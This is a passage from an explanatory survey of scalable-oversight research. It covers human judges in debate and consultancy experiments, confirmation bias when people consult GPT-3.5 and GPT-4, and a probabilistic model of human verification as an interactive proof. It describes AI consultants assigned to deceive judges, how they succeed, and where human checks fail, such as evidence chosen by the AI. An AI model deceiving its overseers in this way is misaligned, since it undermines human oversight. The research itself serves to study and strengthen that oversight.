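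All 19 participants worked for New York University, and most had competitive debating experience. They served as both agents and judges. After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue.

The overall accuracy of 74% in consultancy covers both honest and dishonest consultants, and the dishonest ones deceived the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues examined the roughly 25 consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict. In 52% of them, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant, and there was no one else to quote it. Some judges did extract the evidence by careful questioning, but Michael and colleagues expect this to become harder with longer sources and more skilful consultants.

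Consultants quoted more new text per round than both debaters combined, and revealed 5.8% of the story on average, compared with 3.5% in a debate. Judges in consultancies had more evidence that was certainly genuine but still made more mistakes. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters need to quote less because a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent fails to refute it. Bob's unused pixel makes a claim more credible in the same way.

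In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had not used an important piece of evidence. In a third of them, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after switching sides, which gave the debaters no chance to respond. A rule requiring one more round would prevent judges from stopping this early.

Judges' final stated confidence also matched their accuracy more closely in debate, where the average gap was 0.11, compared with 0.17 in consultancy. Still, when debate judges were at least 95% confident, they were right only 88% of the time.

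The scoring rule penalized misplaced confidence. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the true answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. The average was −0.89 in debate and −1.24 in consultancy. Consultancy judges picked the right answer 74% of the time, but they would have scored higher, at −1, by reporting 50% at the start and stopping. Extra rounds lowered their scores by about 0.2 on average. A judge who was right 74% of the time and always reported 74% confidence would have scored about −0.83 before that deduction, so the rest of the gap comes from poor calibration.

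Replacing the human agents with GPT-4 removed debate's advantage. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference too small to be meaningful. They were more accurate when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%), apparently because its lies were easy to detect. Results from consultancies with an unskilled liar are weak evidence of how well judges would do with a skilled one.

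In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues made the agents more persuasive by having GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and a second model select one. The second model was prompted to predict what the judge would find convincing. Debates and consultancies lasted three rounds and had the same word limit. The experimenters recruited 30 people as judges, trained and tested them, and kept 21 based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts.

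| Agents | Debate | Assigned consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People, in the study by Michael and colleagues | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4, in the study by Michael and colleagues | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, in the study by Khan and colleagues | 88% | 78% |

In the study by Khan and colleagues, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, so both protocols helped. Letting judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy, which is surprising because questions should let judges direct the debate towards unclear points.

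In these debates, the judges' confidence helped identify which verdicts to trust. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and 94% of the verdicts on them were right. The accuracy figures imply that the discarded verdicts were right about 77% of the time. An overseer could get a second opinion on those questions. At every confidence threshold, the remaining verdicts were more accurate in debate than in consultancy.

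The errors resembled those in the earlier study. In debate, judges most often erred because the agent with the right answer argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. In consultancy, they most often erred because they failed to draw out key quotations from an agent with the wrong answer.

Khan and colleagues cite two studies from 2022 in which Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading questions. The later experiments in which debate did help depended on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without these, a dishonest agent could invent a different story in which its answer is right, and the judge would have no way to discover this.

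### Advice that is usually right

In the reading experiments, consultants had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and judges began with no strong opinion. Someone who consults a real AI system, however, usually knows which answer it favours and expects it to be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Confirmation bias*. They told participants that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions, so anyone who simply accepted its answers would score 75%.

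The first experiment had 192 participants, recruited online. Each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They answered alone, talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then answered again. Before the conversation, half of them also read an argument for each answer, a setup that resembles a one-turn debate.

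Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% the AI achieved alone. The AI's direct answer was right on three of each participant's four questions and wrong on the other, so the published figures show where people gained and lost.

| The AI's direct answer | Questions answered | Participants right after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 576 | about 473 (82%) |
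| Wrong | 192 | 72 (38%) |

People avoided 72 of the mistakes GPT-3.5 made when answering directly, but gave wrong answers to about 100 questions that it had answered correctly. Recchia and colleagues read the conversations for those 72 questions. In 20, GPT-3.5 switched to the right answer during the conversation and stayed with it. In 40, people caught it contradicting itself, worked out the answer by combining its replies to different questions, or did both. A model that lied or erred consistently would give people fewer contradictions to find.

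Reading both arguments made people more sceptical of the AI's answer. Their log-odds for that answer rose by 1.07 on average, compared with 1.60 for the other group. Someone who started at 50% would end at 74% with the first shift and 83% with the second. The group that read both arguments was also more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned this analysis.

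The more sceptical group had an overall accuracy of 73%, against 69% for the other group, but its improvement from the first answer to the last was not significantly larger, and its probability estimates were less accurate. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to the other group's greater confidence in the AI, which was usually right. With a less accurate AI, the same scepticism could be an advantage.

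### Research that increases confidence in a wrong answer

The second experiment gave people access to the web and much more time. The 106 participants were freelancers in the United Kingdom, and each received 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, they stated a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and stated a new probability. They then spent about 20 minutes looking for the right answer online, without AI, and gave a final probability. One group also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

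The lists did not improve accuracy. The group that received them was right 73% of the time, and the group without them 74%. Among the first 67 participants, the lists slightly but significantly reduced accuracy. They made no difference among the remaining 39, who worked under revised instructions and could earn $15 for each correct answer. Experts judged that only about 40% of the research questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

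Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong and even when they were paid for being right. The increase was smaller for wrong answers, so the research provided some protection. Recchia and colleagues attribute the remaining increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. They suspect that participants gained confidence in the AI's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims.

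One of the Lojban questions shows how this can happen. Participants had to choose the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The two candidates differ in a single word, *klaku* or *krixa*, so only the meanings of those words matter. But GPT-4 also explained the opening phrase, which is identical in both, and asked people to verify that phrase in its third research question. Someone who did so would find that GPT-4 was right about the phrase and might trust it more, without learning anything about which translation was better.

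Confirmation bias may not be the whole explanation. Questions that mislead GPT-4 may be hard to research, and the web may contain the same misconceptions. One could separate these causes by comparing the participants with people who researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer, but there were only ten such people. They were right 73% of the time, about the same as the others, but their scores varied widely. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%.

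In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who consulted a language model on difficult questions did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Much of the benefit may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. This strategy helps only when people know things the model doesn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

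Other research fits this explanation. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Scalable oversight is concerned with the second situation. Recchia and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Rosbach and colleagues that observed confirmation bias in computational pathology, where software helps analyse medical images.

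In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which any oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy when the judges were human and the consultant was a modern AI model. In October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reported that debate improved people's judgements, but it compared debate with assigned rather than open consultancy.

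### A person who may make mistakes as a verifier

More research time did not prevent these errors, which raises the question of what kind of checking would. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026) describes a person who reviews a fixed claim through a series of small checks. If any check fails, the person rejects the claim. If enough checks pass, the person accepts it. Two things can go wrong with each check:

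- A false claim may pass a check that the person carries out correctly. The probability of this is at most q.
- The person may carry out the check incorrectly. The probability of doing it correctly is at least c.

A check is certain to help only if the person does it correctly and it also exposes the error, which happens with a probability of at least c(1 − q). The probability that a false claim passes one check is therefore at most

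q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

After n checks of the same kind, the person accepts a false claim with probability at most q̄ⁿ. A true claim also has to pass every check, so if the AI supplies what each check requires with probability at least a, the person accepts it with probability at least (ac)ⁿ.

In this example, a check catches a false claim half the time (q = 0.5), and the AI always supplies what the check requires (a = 1). If the person carries out 90% of checks correctly, q̄ = 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The table compares this person with one who carries out 99% correctly.

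| Checks | False claim accepted, at most (c = 0.90) | True claim accepted, at least (c = 0.90) | False claim accepted, at most (c = 0.99) | True claim accepted, at least (c = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 90% | 51% | 99% |
| 3 | 17% | 73% | 13% | 97% |
| 6 | 3% | 53% | 2% | 94% |

With the less reliable person, six checks are enough to stop most false claims, but the guarantee for true claims falls to 53%, and more checks would lower it further. Making each check easier improves the results for both true and false claims, so a designer may gain more from a clearer display than from a longer review.

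The same formula can show when small checks are better than one large one. To verify that a matrix C is the product of A and B, a person could multiply A by B and compare the result with C. If the person makes no mistakes, a wrong product never passes, so q is 0. A quicker method, Freivalds' check, multiplies both sides of AB = C by a random column of 0s and 1s and compares the results. A wrong product passes with probability at most 0.5.

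In the paper's example, a reviewer with a fixed amount of effort wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and reject at most 10% of true ones. Full multiplication is tiring, and the reviewer does it correctly with probability 0.938, so the bound on accepting a false claim is 6.2%, which misses the target. With five quick checks, that bound falls to 3.3% and the reviewer still accepts a true claim with probability at least 91%, which meets both targets. The reliability figures are assumptions, and full multiplication would also meet both targets if it were half as demanding.

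Other tasks suit the method less well. Suppose an organiser wants to know whether an AI's conference schedule is free of conflicts, such as a speaker with two talks at once, and each check covers one of 100 requirements at random. If only one requirement fails, a check can miss the conflict with a probability of 0.99. With c at 0.9, q̄ is 0.991, and it takes 332 checks to bring the bound on false acceptance below 5%, which is more than the 300 needed to go through the whole list three times.

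A useful value of q is even harder to find for image classification, because there is no complete list of what makes a photograph a picture of a cat, as there is of a schedule's requirements. Looking at evidence the agent has chosen doesn't supply a bound either. Inspecting cells a and c could never expose the 3 that passed for an 8, so q is 1 for that check. Questions suggested by the AI's answers have the same weakness, unless the person also makes random checks that the AI cannot influence.

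*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* does not test whether people can carry out such checks reliably. Its simulations use a language model as the verifier, so they cannot give a value of c for people. In earlier work that the paper cites, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained models with prover-verifier games, and people with limited time then found the models' solutions easier to check. This suggests that training the agent can make checking easier for the human, at least for solutions a person can follow.

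Splitting an argument into steps has had less success. In experiments by Saunders and colleagues (2020), each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges identified some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes an experiment to test whether smaller checks help. Three groups would get the same claims and the same total time. One group would review each whole claim at once, another would check fixed pieces of evidence, and the third would ask the AI for the same evidence piece by piece.
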